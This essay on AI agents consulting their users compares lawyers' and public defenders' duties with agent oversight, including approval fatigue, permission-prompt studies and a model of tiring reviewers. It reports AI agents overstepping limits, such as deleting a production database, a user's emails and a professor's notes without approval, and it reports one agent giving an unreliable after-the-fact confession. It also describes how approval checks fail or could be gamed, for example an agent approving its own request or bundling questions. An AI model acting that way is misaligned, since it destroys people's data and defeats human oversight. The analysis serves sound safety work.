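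Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer keys with narrower powers, but admits that its process for creating keys made it easiest to create one with too many powers. He also admits that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, while the API deleted it immediately. Railway's staff knew this before Crane's database disappeared. On 13 April, the customer antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong volume with the same command, and an employee answered that the API bypassed the 48-hour safeguard.

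Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published the reply as a written confession. In it, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken its rules. The reply is poor evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model can produce a convincing explanation for any action after the fact, and an angry question makes an apology the most likely answer. The rule the agent quoted forbade destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, so it did not cover the deletion.

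The command itself is much better evidence, and Crane and Railway agree about it. They also agree that the key was too powerful and that the API deleted the volume immediately. Crane's account is the source for the nine-second figure, the credential problem and the agent's safety rules. When the recovery became public, Tom's Hardware had not seen a statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

### What could have saved the data

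Both agents could have asked first. Yue's old emails and the credential problem in a test system could have waited all weekend, so the exception for emergencies wouldn't apply to either case. Yue would have seen a list of emails and crossed out the ones she wanted to keep. Asking Crane might have helped less, because an agent that mistook the production volume for test storage would have asked to delete test storage, and he might have said yes. Consultation protects the principal from an agent's mistake only if the question includes enough information for the principal to notice the mistake.

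A working stop command would have saved the emails that Yue's agent had not yet reached. She spotted the problem while it was happening and spent three minutes sending messages before she ran to the computer. The release notes for a test version of OpenClaw numbered for 24 February, the day after her post, suggest why those messages failed. They list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" among new phrases that halt the agent (OpenClaw, 2026). If the program did not recognise these phrases before, it would have treated two of her orders as ordinary conversation. The new version still requires the phrase to be the whole message, so "Stop don't do anything" may not have worked even then. A single stop button would have been easier to use in a panic. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026), users on certain connections can now correct work in progress without waiting for the model to finish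 its response.

Crane had at most nine seconds to intervene. He would have had to be watching the screen, identify the volume from a string of letters and digits, realise that the key would work on it and press stop. If the nine seconds began when the agent sent the command, stopping Cursor would not have helped, because Railway was already carrying out the deletion. Even when an agent deletes files one by one, a person may be far too slow. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in September a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that rate, a user who took ten seconds to notice and react would have lost more than 4,000 files.

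Railway could have held the command until Crane replied to a text message naming the volume and warning that it contained live data. That check would not have depended on how quickly Crane reacted or what the agent remembered. The message would have to reach him through a channel the agent could not use, because an agent that can type the volume's name into a box can approve its own request. Railway did not ask for confirmation because its customers also run automatic scripts that delete things when nobody is there to answer. Those customers would need some other arrangement.

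For Yue, the outside system was her email account. She wanted only suggestions, so she could have given the agent permission to read messages but not delete them. Even if it had then lost her instruction, it could not have deleted her emails.

Railway made deletion recoverable by waiting 48 hours before it destroys a volume, whether the command comes through the website or the API. It also emails a link for cancelling the deletion, the company told one customer, meirelon, in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*. The delay suits fast agents particularly well, because the owner gets two days to notice a mistake that took nine seconds. The recoverable copy has to be somewhere the agent cannot delete it. Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that in November Claude erased a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes when he wanted some pages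 renumbered. He recovered them from old versions that Dropbox, a file storage service, had kept where the agent could not reach them.

Undo has limits too. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, describes losing data through a command run inside the database. That command empties the disk without deleting it, so delaying volume deletion would not obviously help. Recovery also takes time, and PocketOS got its data back only after its customers had spent a Saturday renting out cars without their records.

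### A duty made of text

Suppose a client tells his lawyer in March to bring him every settlement offer, and by October she has forgotten the conversation and lost her notes. She must still bring him an offer that arrives in October, because the rules of professional conduct require it even if he never mentioned settlement. If she didn't bring it because she forgot, she would breach that duty. For Yue's agent, the requirement to wait was a sentence in the text that the model received. If the summary left that sentence out, as Yue believes, the agent went on working with no sign that anything was missing.

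Keeping the sentence in the text doesn't guarantee that the agent will obey it, as the 13 deletions after a fresh reminder show. Crane had also set safety rules for his project. He concluded that system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, are "advisory, not enforcing". OpenClaw apologised to Yue and told her it had saved a "hard rule" in its memory to get explicit approval before acting. Such a rule may survive compaction better than a chat message, but the model can still fail to follow it.

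Training is the closest thing an AI agent has to a lawyer's standing duty. Developers can train a model to be careful with irreversible actions, and compaction does not remove what it has learned. This may partly explain why Wang and colleagues' agent deleted nothing in 47 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the instruction, although it may simply have kept making suggestions. But training only makes a deletion less likely, and whatever caution Claude Opus 4.6 had learned did not protect PocketOS's database.

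Rule 1.4 can't physically stop a lawyer from accepting a settlement without consulting her client either. It works well enough because she knows the rule and could lose her career for breaking it, and because the other side will usually wait while she calls her client.

There is a good case that both deletions were engineering faults and leave the consultation model untouched. Yue and Crane would have been better off if their agents had followed the lawyer's rule, so the rule was sound. The customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April made much the same mistake as Crane's agent, and nobody would conclude that people cannot consult each other. In *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Jacobs (2026) notes that Crane himself put more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups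 from volume delete?*, one user who answered sungkhum thought that customers would be fine as long as they did not leave a powerful key in a random file.

Engineers can also make instructions harder to lose. Wang and colleagues used a small second model to keep a separate list of the user's lasting instructions and attach it to every summary. The list kept more than 90 per cent of the instructions, while the ordinary summaries they tested kept 17 per cent on average. OpenClaw now reserves a quarter of the space for the user's older messages when a history is too long to summarise whole. Its developers still call their fallback for failed summaries "deliberately lossy".

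The reply is right about how to prevent similar deletions, but most of the remedies work by making consultation less important. A 48-hour delay protects Crane even from an agent that never asks before deleting, and read-only access would do the same for Yue. If a principal is safe only when another system blocks or reverses the agent's actions, she is not relying on the agent to consult her the way a client relies on a lawyer.

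However, these protections cover only what someone thought of in advance. Railway can delay every command to delete a volume, but it cannot easily tell that a routine-looking change to a table will cancel a thousand bookings. A lawyer's duty to consult doesn't depend on a list of dangerous commands, and it would cover this change because the bookings matter to the client. An agent that recognises such cases and asks is still useful, since nobody can build a safeguard for every one. Permanent deletion is easy to foresee, so the system that carries out the command should enforce the stop.

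## Public defenders with a thousand cases a year

An agent that asks about everything its safeguards don't cover may have dozens of questions a day, and the person answering them may have several agents. American courts have dealt with a similar problem with public defenders, the lawyers governments pay to represent criminal defendants who cannot afford a lawyer. Public defenders owe their clients the same consultation as any other lawyer, but some have had far too many clients to provide it.

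### Under an hour for each client

In June 2011, three people facing criminal charges sued the cities of Mount Vernon and Burlington in Washington State, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The cities had hired two lawyers, Richard Sybrandy and Morgan Witt, as public defenders for their municipal courts. Each lawyer also ran a private practice and closed about 1,000 public defence cases a year from 2009 to 2011. Witt spent 40 per cent of his time on public defence. If he worked 2,000 hours a year, he had about 48 minutes for each case.

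The *Memorandum of Decision* (2013) in *Wilbur v. City of Mount Vernon*, from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, describes what clients got in that time. They mostly spoke with their lawyer in the courtroom, with little or no privacy. Judge Robert Lasnik found almost no evidence, across thousands of cases, that either lawyer had investigated anything. The lawyers generally assumed that the police had done their job properly, and they negotiated guilty pleas on that basis. Lasnik called this a "meet and plead" system. When asked why so few cases had gone to trial, Witt answered that "we all knew where we were going".

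The contract encouraged this by giving the lawyers a flat annual fee, out of which they had to pay for investigators and assistants, so any help they hired reduced their own income (Carroll, 2013, *USDOJ calls for binding workload controls*). In 2008 Sybrandy had told the cities that he could not do everything in the proposed contract for the money on offer. The cities struck out or ignored some of the requirements, including ones about contact with clients, instead of paying more.

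After the lawsuit began, the cities hired a new firm, Mountain Law, for $17,500 a month. They expected it to take over about 1,700 cases, so the first month's pay came to roughly $10 a case. The firm's lawyers were more willing to talk to clients and tried to schedule a meeting with each one. But they were in court so often that many clients still first met them at a hearing. Sometimes a plea offer was already waiting, and the client could accept it or come back another day.

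### Why good outcomes were not enough

Witnesses for the cities pointed out that the prosecutors were also short of time and money, and were offering such lenient deals that a defence lawyer with unlimited time might not have got a better one. Lasnik accepted that many clients, perhaps the vast majority, got a reasonable result. He still held that the cities had violated the Sixth Amendment, the part of the U.S. Constitution that guarantees the assistance of a lawyer in criminal cases.

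The people suing Mount Vernon and Burlington complained that they had a lawyer in name only. Because they were not complaining about particular mistakes, they did not have to prove that a better lawyer would have won them a better deal.

Lasnik also explained why a reasonable result did not show that the lawyer had done her job. A defence lawyer may decide not to investigate a case, but she has to base that decision partly on what her client tells her. Without a private conversation, she may not know that he has a defence, is mentally ill or is not a citizen. Accepting even an excellent plea bargain is terrible advice if the client is innocent or if a conviction would ruin his immigration status. A lawyer who hasn't spoken to her clients can't tell which of them the bargain would harm, even if it suits most of them.

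Lasnik was not surprised that judges and prosecutors who worked with the defenders had seen nothing wrong. They had watched clients say they understood their guilty pleas, but could not know whether the lawyer had ever talked to the client in private or read anything beyond the police report.

### Fewer cases, not less consultation

Lasnik ordered the cities to hire a supervisor for at least 20 hours a week. She had to check whether the defenders spoke privately with each new client within 72 hours and explained that only the client could accept a plea offer. She also had to read 15 randomly chosen files from each lawyer every quarter. Lawyers quoted in the ACLU's *Federal Court Finds Public Defense System Violates Constitutional Rights of Indigent Defendants* believed that no federal court had appointed such a supervisor before. Her work ended in July 2017. In *Order Extending Time of Supervision*,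 Lasnik (2017) wrote that the conditions that led to his original order no longer existed, but he shared her concern about whether the improvement would last.

He refused to set a maximum number of cases because he thought no number could define adequate representation. Washington's Supreme Court had already set a statewide limit. From September 2013, a full-time defender could take at most 400 misdemeanours (less serious crimes) a year, or 300 in places that counted a difficult case as more than one. *Guidance for Public Defense Attorneys* quotes a calculation that 400 cases leave 5.2 hours for each, even if the lawyer never takes a holiday. The U.S. Justice Department, which filed a statement in *Wilbur*, argued that a limit would not work unless defenders had the authority to refuse cases above it and someone considered how difficult their cases were.

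The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 06-441* (2006) applies the ordinary rules on competence, diligence and communication to public defenders and makes no exception for heavy caseloads, so an overloaded lawyer can't solve the problem by consulting each client less. She must turn down new clients. If that isn't enough, she must pass cases to colleagues or ask the court's permission to withdraw from some. If her supervisor gives her no reasonable help, she must take the problem to someone more senior. A supervisor who knows she is overloaded and does nothing is responsible for her breach of the rules.

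The opinion's weak point is that if the court refuses to let the lawyer withdraw, she has to carry on as best she can. Washington has partly dealt with this. Yu (2026), in *In the Matter of the Detention of M.E*, wrote for the state's Supreme Court that its caseload limits are mandatory and that judges cannot order lawyers to exceed them. But according to the state bar association's guidance (WSBA, *Defense Standards*), a lawyer who exceeds a limit has not necessarily broken the ethics rules.

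The limits are also becoming much stricter. Since January 2026 the standard for misdemeanours has been 120 case credits a year, and harder cases can count for more. Local governments have ten years to reach it, and the Washington Supreme Court's *Clarifying Order* (2025) requires them to cut at least 18 credits each year. If a defender has 1,650 hours a year for casework, as the bar association assumes, the time for an average case will rise from about four hours to nearly 14.

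That will be expensive. Counties spent about $240 million on public defence in 2025 and expect to need $471 million by 2032, according to *Public Defense Crisis is an Opportunity for Change* (Washington State Bar News, 2026). The Washington State Association of Counties predicts in *Unfunded Mandate Threatens to Decimate Public Safety and Local Budgets* that counties' direct costs will at least triple. Money may not be enough. In 2024 King County had funds to hire more lawyers for people facing involuntary psychiatric commitment, but it could not find the lawyers.

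### When the principal runs out of time

In Mount Vernon the lawyers' time was scarce, but with an AI agent it is the principal's time that is scarce. The agent can write a page of explanation for each of 10,000 files it wants to delete, but the principal has to read the pages. If the agent takes 300 actions a day and she spends two minutes considering each one, she will need ten hours a day, and she may get tired and start approving actions without reading the explanations.

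The usual remedy for overloaded public defenders is to hire more of them, so that each client gets more attention. Adding AI agents would make things worse, because their principal would have less attention for each one. A faster agent has the same effect if it reaches its next question sooner. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats supervising hundreds of agents as a problem of allocating attention, because a person cannot follow that many as closely as one.

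The principal may not notice that she has too much to review. Sybrandy and Witt both testified that they had not felt rushed or overworked. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents do more than people can review, and warns that it can begin long before anything visibly fails.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest ways to detect when reviewers approve an agent's work without properly checking it. A company can check whether reviews are getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or plant known errors in the work to see whether the reviewer catches them. Planted errors are probably the better test, because a quick approval may mean the question was easy. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers could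 misuse to judge performance.

### What a cap would look like

A limit on how many AI agents a manager supervises can start from her available hours, like the calculation for public defenders. Suppose she can spend an hour a day on her agents' questions and needs three minutes to understand each one and look up the relevant information. She can then answer 20 questions a day, so if each agent raises five a day, she can supervise four agents. In general, the maximum number of agents is the minutes she has each day divided by the minutes one agent's questions take each day.

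A company that wants to run 40 agents would need ten such managers, who would together spend ten hours a day on questions. At $60 an hour, that costs $600 a day, or $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. If the questions concern contracts and take 15 minutes each instead of the estimated three, a manager can answer only four a day, which is too few even for one agent. A sensible cap would therefore give difficult questions more weight, as Washington's case credits do for difficult cases.

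Training might reduce the time each question takes. *ParallelPilot* (2026), which tested an interface for running several coding agents at once, proposes teaching developers when to intervene and how to divide their attention. It is still unclear whether such training works.

If the cap applied only to questions, an agent could comply by asking no more that day and continuing its work, or by putting 500 unrelated deletions into a single question. Mount Vernon did something similar in 2012 by redefining "case" so that some matters no longer counted towards a lawyer's caseload. Capping the number of agents per person avoids this, but a single agent can still produce more questions than anyone can answer.

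The American Bar Association's approach is to limit the work. For agents, this means that once the manager's hour is up, an agent must leave any step that needs her decision until the next day and turn down new jobs that are likely to need one. It can still do work that doesn't need her decision, such as sorting files by date.

Grouping questions can save the user's attention if the questions are related. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show the user all the changes at once. A manager can reasonably make one decision about 200 copies of the same invoice, but would still have to decide on 200 unrelated contracts one at a time, even if they came in a single list.

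With a cap, the company would also lose the work the extra agents could have done. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that effective oversight can undermine the main attraction of these systems, their ability to work on their own. Still, delaying an agent's work usually does less harm than delaying a defendant's case, because a defendant without a lawyer may be waiting in jail, while work on old files in a shared drive can wait a few days.

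The case for making the cap compulsory is weaker than in public defence, because a manager who starts 40 agents has chosen her own workload, whereas the defendants in Mount Vernon did not choose their lawyers' caseloads. If the agents work only on her private files, she can reasonably take the risk. But if they handle other people's pension records or car bookings, people who never agreed to the risk could be harmed because she was too busy to read an agent's question.

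### Good outcomes in routine software work

Lasnik's decision doesn't apply directly to AI agents, because their users have no constitutional right to be consulted. His argument about informed judgement might still apply, because an agent, like a lawyer, can lack a fact that only its principal knows.

Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up a slow sales report. The agent rewrites the code without consulting anyone, and the report now takes two seconds instead of 40. A programmer checks that the figures are the same and could restore the old code in a minute. Asking first would have achieved little. The good outcome makes up for the missing consultation in this case because the programmer can verify it without any new information from the company.

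Now suppose the agent speeds up the report by permanently deleting orders more than five years old. The report never displayed those orders, so its figures are still correct and every automated test passes. But the finance director needs the deleted orders for a tax audit in the spring. The result looks good to everyone who doesn't know about the audit, just as a lenient plea bargain looks good to a judge who doesn't know the defendant is innocent. Mitchell and colleagues report that even experienced developers tend to assume code is correct if it passes its tests.

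The evidence that people can safely wait to review an agent's work until it has finished comes mostly from small tasks. The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) gave their agents fairly small tasks, so watching the agents in real time was optional and checking the work later was easier. Twelve of the developers worked at the same technology company, and the study calls for research on longer and more complex tasks.

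Lasnik's view should therefore not hold for routine software work if someone can check the result against what the principal wanted and easily undo it before anyone else is harmed. Many code changes meet these conditions, so the agent can make them without asking and report them periodically, as lawyers may do with routine matters. It should still ask before deleting the old orders, even if similar deletions have turned out well.

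Someone also has to check that the outcomes are good. If the agent makes 300 changes a day and 1 per cent are wrong, it introduces three errors daily. A reviewer who examines 15 changes chosen at random will miss all three on most days, but over a month she would probably see a few errors and learn roughly how common they are. If dropping unnecessary questions cut each agent's total from five a day to one, the manager's hour would cover 20 agents instead of four, or ten if she spent half of it checking samples.

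## Users who approve nearly every permission prompt

A manager with an hour a day for her agents' questions can answer 20 of them, but only if she reads the twentieth as carefully as the first. Claude Code provides the best evidence on whether people do this, because Anthropic can count how often its users approve permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93 per cent of them, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97 per cent.

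Anthropic attributes this partly to approval fatigue, a decline in attention that leads people to approve repeated requests without examining them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity, an AI search company, also considers approval fatigue a core vulnerability. Refusals fell from 7 per cent to 3 per cent between the two Anthropic accounts, and Anthropic does not explain why. Users may have become less careful, or newer models may have made fewer requests that deserved a refusal.

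### Clicking yes, or turning the prompts off

According to Anthropic's economic research, people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Anthropic estimates that permission prompts require users to make dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day, often while they are busy with something else. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 people who answered their survey questions about permission requests, about 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 21 per cent said they approved by default, and 34 per cent said they had become less careful over time. Carelessness is probably more common than these figures suggest, because people don't always notice that they have stopped reading.

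Many users have gone further and reduced the number of prompts they see. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules allow any shell command. Far more allow any script in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad, because a Python script can delete files, upload them or start any other program. A user who writes such a rule to avoid approving the same test script 30 times a day also lets a script that deletes everything on a shared drive run without a prompt.

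At some point, 62 per cent of users had pressed "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that skips almost all prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. So the 97 per cent approval rate covers only the requests that users still saw.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that the user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. These reports can't show how risky it is to turn prompts off, because people rarely file a report when an unsupervised agent works properly.

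Many developers who carefully review their agents' code still approve some actions without looking closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action this way. The figure was 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Reviewing the code is not enough to catch every harmful command, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

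Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and click through more prompts. They also found that developers who gave their agents more freedom tended to look less closely at the requests they still received.

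### One dangerous command among the routine ones

None of this shows how often people approve something they should have refused. To measure that, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who believed they were joining a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and answered Claude Code's permission prompts. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about the prompts. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the answer. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

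Anthropic reports that 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the command, while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused six that the classifier allowed. Another 110 dangerous commands got past both. The testers would therefore have added very little as a second line of defence. If either a refusal or a block had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, six more than the classifier alone.

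Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

Every tester in the study faced a command that deserved a refusal, so no approval of it was sensible. This is an important advantage over approval rates from ordinary use, which mix careless approvals with sensible ones. The study is a large-scale version of the planted-error test that Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

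But the testers had nothing of their own to lose. A tester who sees a command that would wipe a practice project might reasonably assume that the people running the study have a copy, or that the damage is their problem. She might look harder at a command that could destroy a year of her own work. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being watched, which probably made them more careful. It's hard to say which effect was larger, so 13.6 per cent is a poor estimate of what users do on their own projects. Still, the estimate would have to be very far off for the prompts to be a good safeguard.

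The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. Someone who approves prompts without reading them gets through them quickly and is more likely to reach the fiftieth, so the later group may have contained more careless people from the start. Anthropic also doesn't say how often the testers refused harmless commands, which would show whether the 143 who refused were paying attention or were cautious about everything.

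Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and it promotes auto mode as a way to let Claude work longer without interruption. Willison has often warned about the security of coding agents, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) he accepts the study's main point that people who must click "OK" every few steps won't behave safely. He also notes that the classifier missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands.

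Anthropic also looked at real projects, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from users who had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session. In 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did serious damage that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. This can't show that the choice of mode caused the difference, because users chose their own modes, and people who keep manual approval on may do so because they work on live databases. But it does make it less likely that the testers' failure was just a product of the test environment.

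People can recognise a dangerous command when they are looking for one. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, describes a browser game in which players made about 409,000 decisions to approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. They missed about a third of all threats but only 11.7 per cent of the obviously destructive ones, such as a command to delete everything on the computer. The game's creator says that it is not an academic study, and its players may know more about security than most. But the players knew that threats were coming, and roughly a third of the commands were threats, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one threat, without warning, among dozens of routine requests. The difference suggests that the testers mainly lacked attention rather than knowledge.

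The players' alertness also led them to block harmless steps, including 45 per cent of requests to delete old build output, which is routine. Only about a fifth of them caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. A developer this suspicious at work would refuse dozens of harmless steps a day, and would probably soon look for the setting that turns the prompts off.

### Could most of the requests be harmless?

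A high approval rate does not by itself show that users are careless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of requests, and someone who approved only 97 per cent would be refusing about 30 times as many as necessary. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The case that users are careless therefore depends on the other evidence.

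It does not explain why 910 of the 1,053 testers approved a command that was plainly dangerous. A better version of the objection is that users may be right not to read the prompts. Suppose a developer sees 200 prompts a day and needs ten seconds to read each one properly, which adds up to 33 minutes a day. If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, she will see one about every 50 working days, after nearly 28 hours of reading. Reading every prompt would waste her time if she has good backups and could repair the damage in an afternoon, but it would be worth the 28 hours if the agent can reach the only copy of a customer's records.

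So a developer who clicks yes without looking may be making a sensible choice about her own files, but she isn't being consulted in any useful sense, because she doesn't take in what she is approving. The product can't distinguish her reflexive yes from a considered one, and it runs the command either way. The judges in Mount Vernon had a similar difficulty when defendants said they understood their guilty pleas. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that when approvals are a formality, the agent is in effect more autonomous than its settings or the company's policy suggests.

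Users might also approve more because the agents have earned their trust. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for this among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents. A pull request is a proposed code change that someone must accept before it is added to a project. Between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent, while the number of comments on particular lines fell by 22 per cent. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

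Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust does, because reviewers who trusted the agents for good reasons would approve more but still inspect the code as closely. That conclusion seems hasty, because reviewers would also have had less to comment on if the agents' code had improved, and the researchers had no direct measure of its quality. Their study leaves the question open, unlike the planted command, because no amount of earned trust justifies approving a plainly dangerous command.

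People's confidence in their supervision is a poor guide to how well they are supervising. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent and were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more of the defects on some tasks than on others. They ran tests and looked at the output, but they did not run the check that would have exposed a hidden defect. Some looked more closely after something visibly broke, though this did not always last.

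### A model of a reviewer who tires

If each question uses up some of the attention available for the next, then asking about more actions could let more danger through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out with a simple model. A program called a guard gives each of an agent's actions a risk score. It refers those above some threshold to a human reviewer and allows the rest. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance that she stops a dangerous action when she is asked about it, depends on how many requests she has had:

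r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))

Here l is the number of requests so far and C is the reviewer's capacity, the number she can handle before she starts to tire. Up to C requests she catches everything. Each request after that lowers her reliability by 2 percentage points, to a minimum of 20 per cent.

A user with a capacity of 25 requests is perfectly reliable for the first 25. At the 45th she is 20 over capacity, so her reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 20, or 0.6. At the 65th she is 40 over, so her reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 40, or 0.2, and from then on she misses four in five dangerous actions.

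Turan ran the model on 125 actions, many of them chosen because they were hard to judge. He had labelled 83 of them as dangerous enough to need a person's approval or to be blocked outright. When the guard referred all 125 to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, 57 per cent of the dangerous actions got through. Referring 80 actions (64 per cent) worked best, and cut that figure to 42 per cent, including the dangerous actions the guard allowed without asking. In the model, a reviewer who gets all 125 requests answers nearly half of them at the lowest level of reliability, while one who gets 80 answers only the last 16 that way. For a reviewer with a capacity of 50, referring 72 per cent of the actions worked best, and let through 22 per cent of the dangerous ones, compared with 39 per cent when all were referred.

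Turan's study had no human participants. He says that he assumed the fatigue instead of measuring it, and that the result follows directly from the assumption. He credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), whose *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* presents a system that decides when to hand a case to a human expert and takes the expert's workload into account. Turan's model can show that asking more questions might protect users less. Whether it does so in practice depends on how real people tire and on which questions get left out.

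The second of these matters more than the paper's main result suggests. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, of which ten are dangerous and evenly spread, and the reviewer has a capacity of 25. If the agent asks about all 100, her average reliability is about 56 per cent, so she catches between five and six of the dangerous actions. If it asks about only 50, picked at random, her average reliability rises to 87 per cent, but she catches fewer, between four and five, because only five of the dangerous actions are among the 50. If a good guard picks the 50 and includes nine of the dangerous actions, the reviewer catches nearly eight.

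In this model, asking about everything works better than dropping questions at random, because even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five. Asking less helps only if someone can tell which actions are harmless. In the example, the 50 questions would have to include at least seven of the ten dangerous actions to beat asking about everything. A cap on questions, like the limit on public defenders' cases, would do little good without a way to choose which questions to ask.

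The model also greatly overestimates the fresh reviewer, as Turan partly acknowledges. It starts her at 100 per cent, whereas Anthropic's testers refused only about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands they saw early in a session, when they had had little time to tire. If ordinary users perform similarly, an agent that cut out every unnecessary prompt might raise the chance of a refusal from 5 per cent to 17, but users would still approve about five dangerous commands in six.

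### Fewer and larger questions

Claude Code users approve nearly every request to take a single action, but they often reject plans. Anthropic reports that they reject 3 per cent of single-action requests and 39 per cent of plans.

Part of the difference is probably that a plan concerns things the user knows about. A developer may not be sure what a long shell command does, but she can see that the agent intends to rewrite the payment system when she only wanted a new button. Similarly, a lawyer's client may be unable to judge a motion but knows what he wants from the lawsuit. Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65 per cent), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 per cent) or had changed more than they asked for (51 per cent). Only 34 per cent said they stepped in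 because the agent was about to run a risky command.

But the gap between 39 and 3 per cent doesn't measure attention alone. Plans may be wrong more often than commands. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to improve it, whereas refusing a command can stall the work and gives the agent less information. Salerno and colleagues recommend that products let users distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach, because an agent that can't delete a folder with one command may otherwise try another.

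A high-level plan also leaves out the details of individual commands, so a user who approves the plan cannot catch errors in them, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out. A plan to fix PocketOS's login problem, for example, would probably not have mentioned the volume that Crane's agent deleted.

Experienced users of Claude Code seem to be replacing approval in advance with what *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* calls real-time monitoring, which means watching the agent and stopping it when it goes wrong. According to The Decoder, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Monitoring may be a better use of their attention when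 the agent is writing code they can change back, but it does not protect against a deletion that finishes in nine seconds.

Asking fewer questions did not improve people's answers in the most direct test so far. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. One group had to approve or refuse all 18 actions. Another first set general rules, then answered only the requests those rules left open, about 11 on average. The group with fewer prompts approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions it was asked about, while the group that answered every prompt approved 40 per cent.

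That comparison is a little unfair to the group with fewer prompts, because people who disliked a type of action could ban it in advance, leaving the remaining requests to people who were more open to them. But even counting the bans as refusals, this group blocked only about 40 per cent of the unrequested actions, while the other group blocked about 60 per cent. Nobody had real money or private messages at stake, and some participants may have been glad of the insurance. Eighteen prompts are also too few to tire most people, so we can learn little from the experiment about what would happen if an agent went from 200 questions a day to ten. It does show that people who see only a few prompts can still approve many actions they never asked for. Yan found that participants felt equally in control with either system.

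The content of permission prompts seems to matter at least as much as their number. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv and then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so a careful user who reads every word of the prompt will still approve it.

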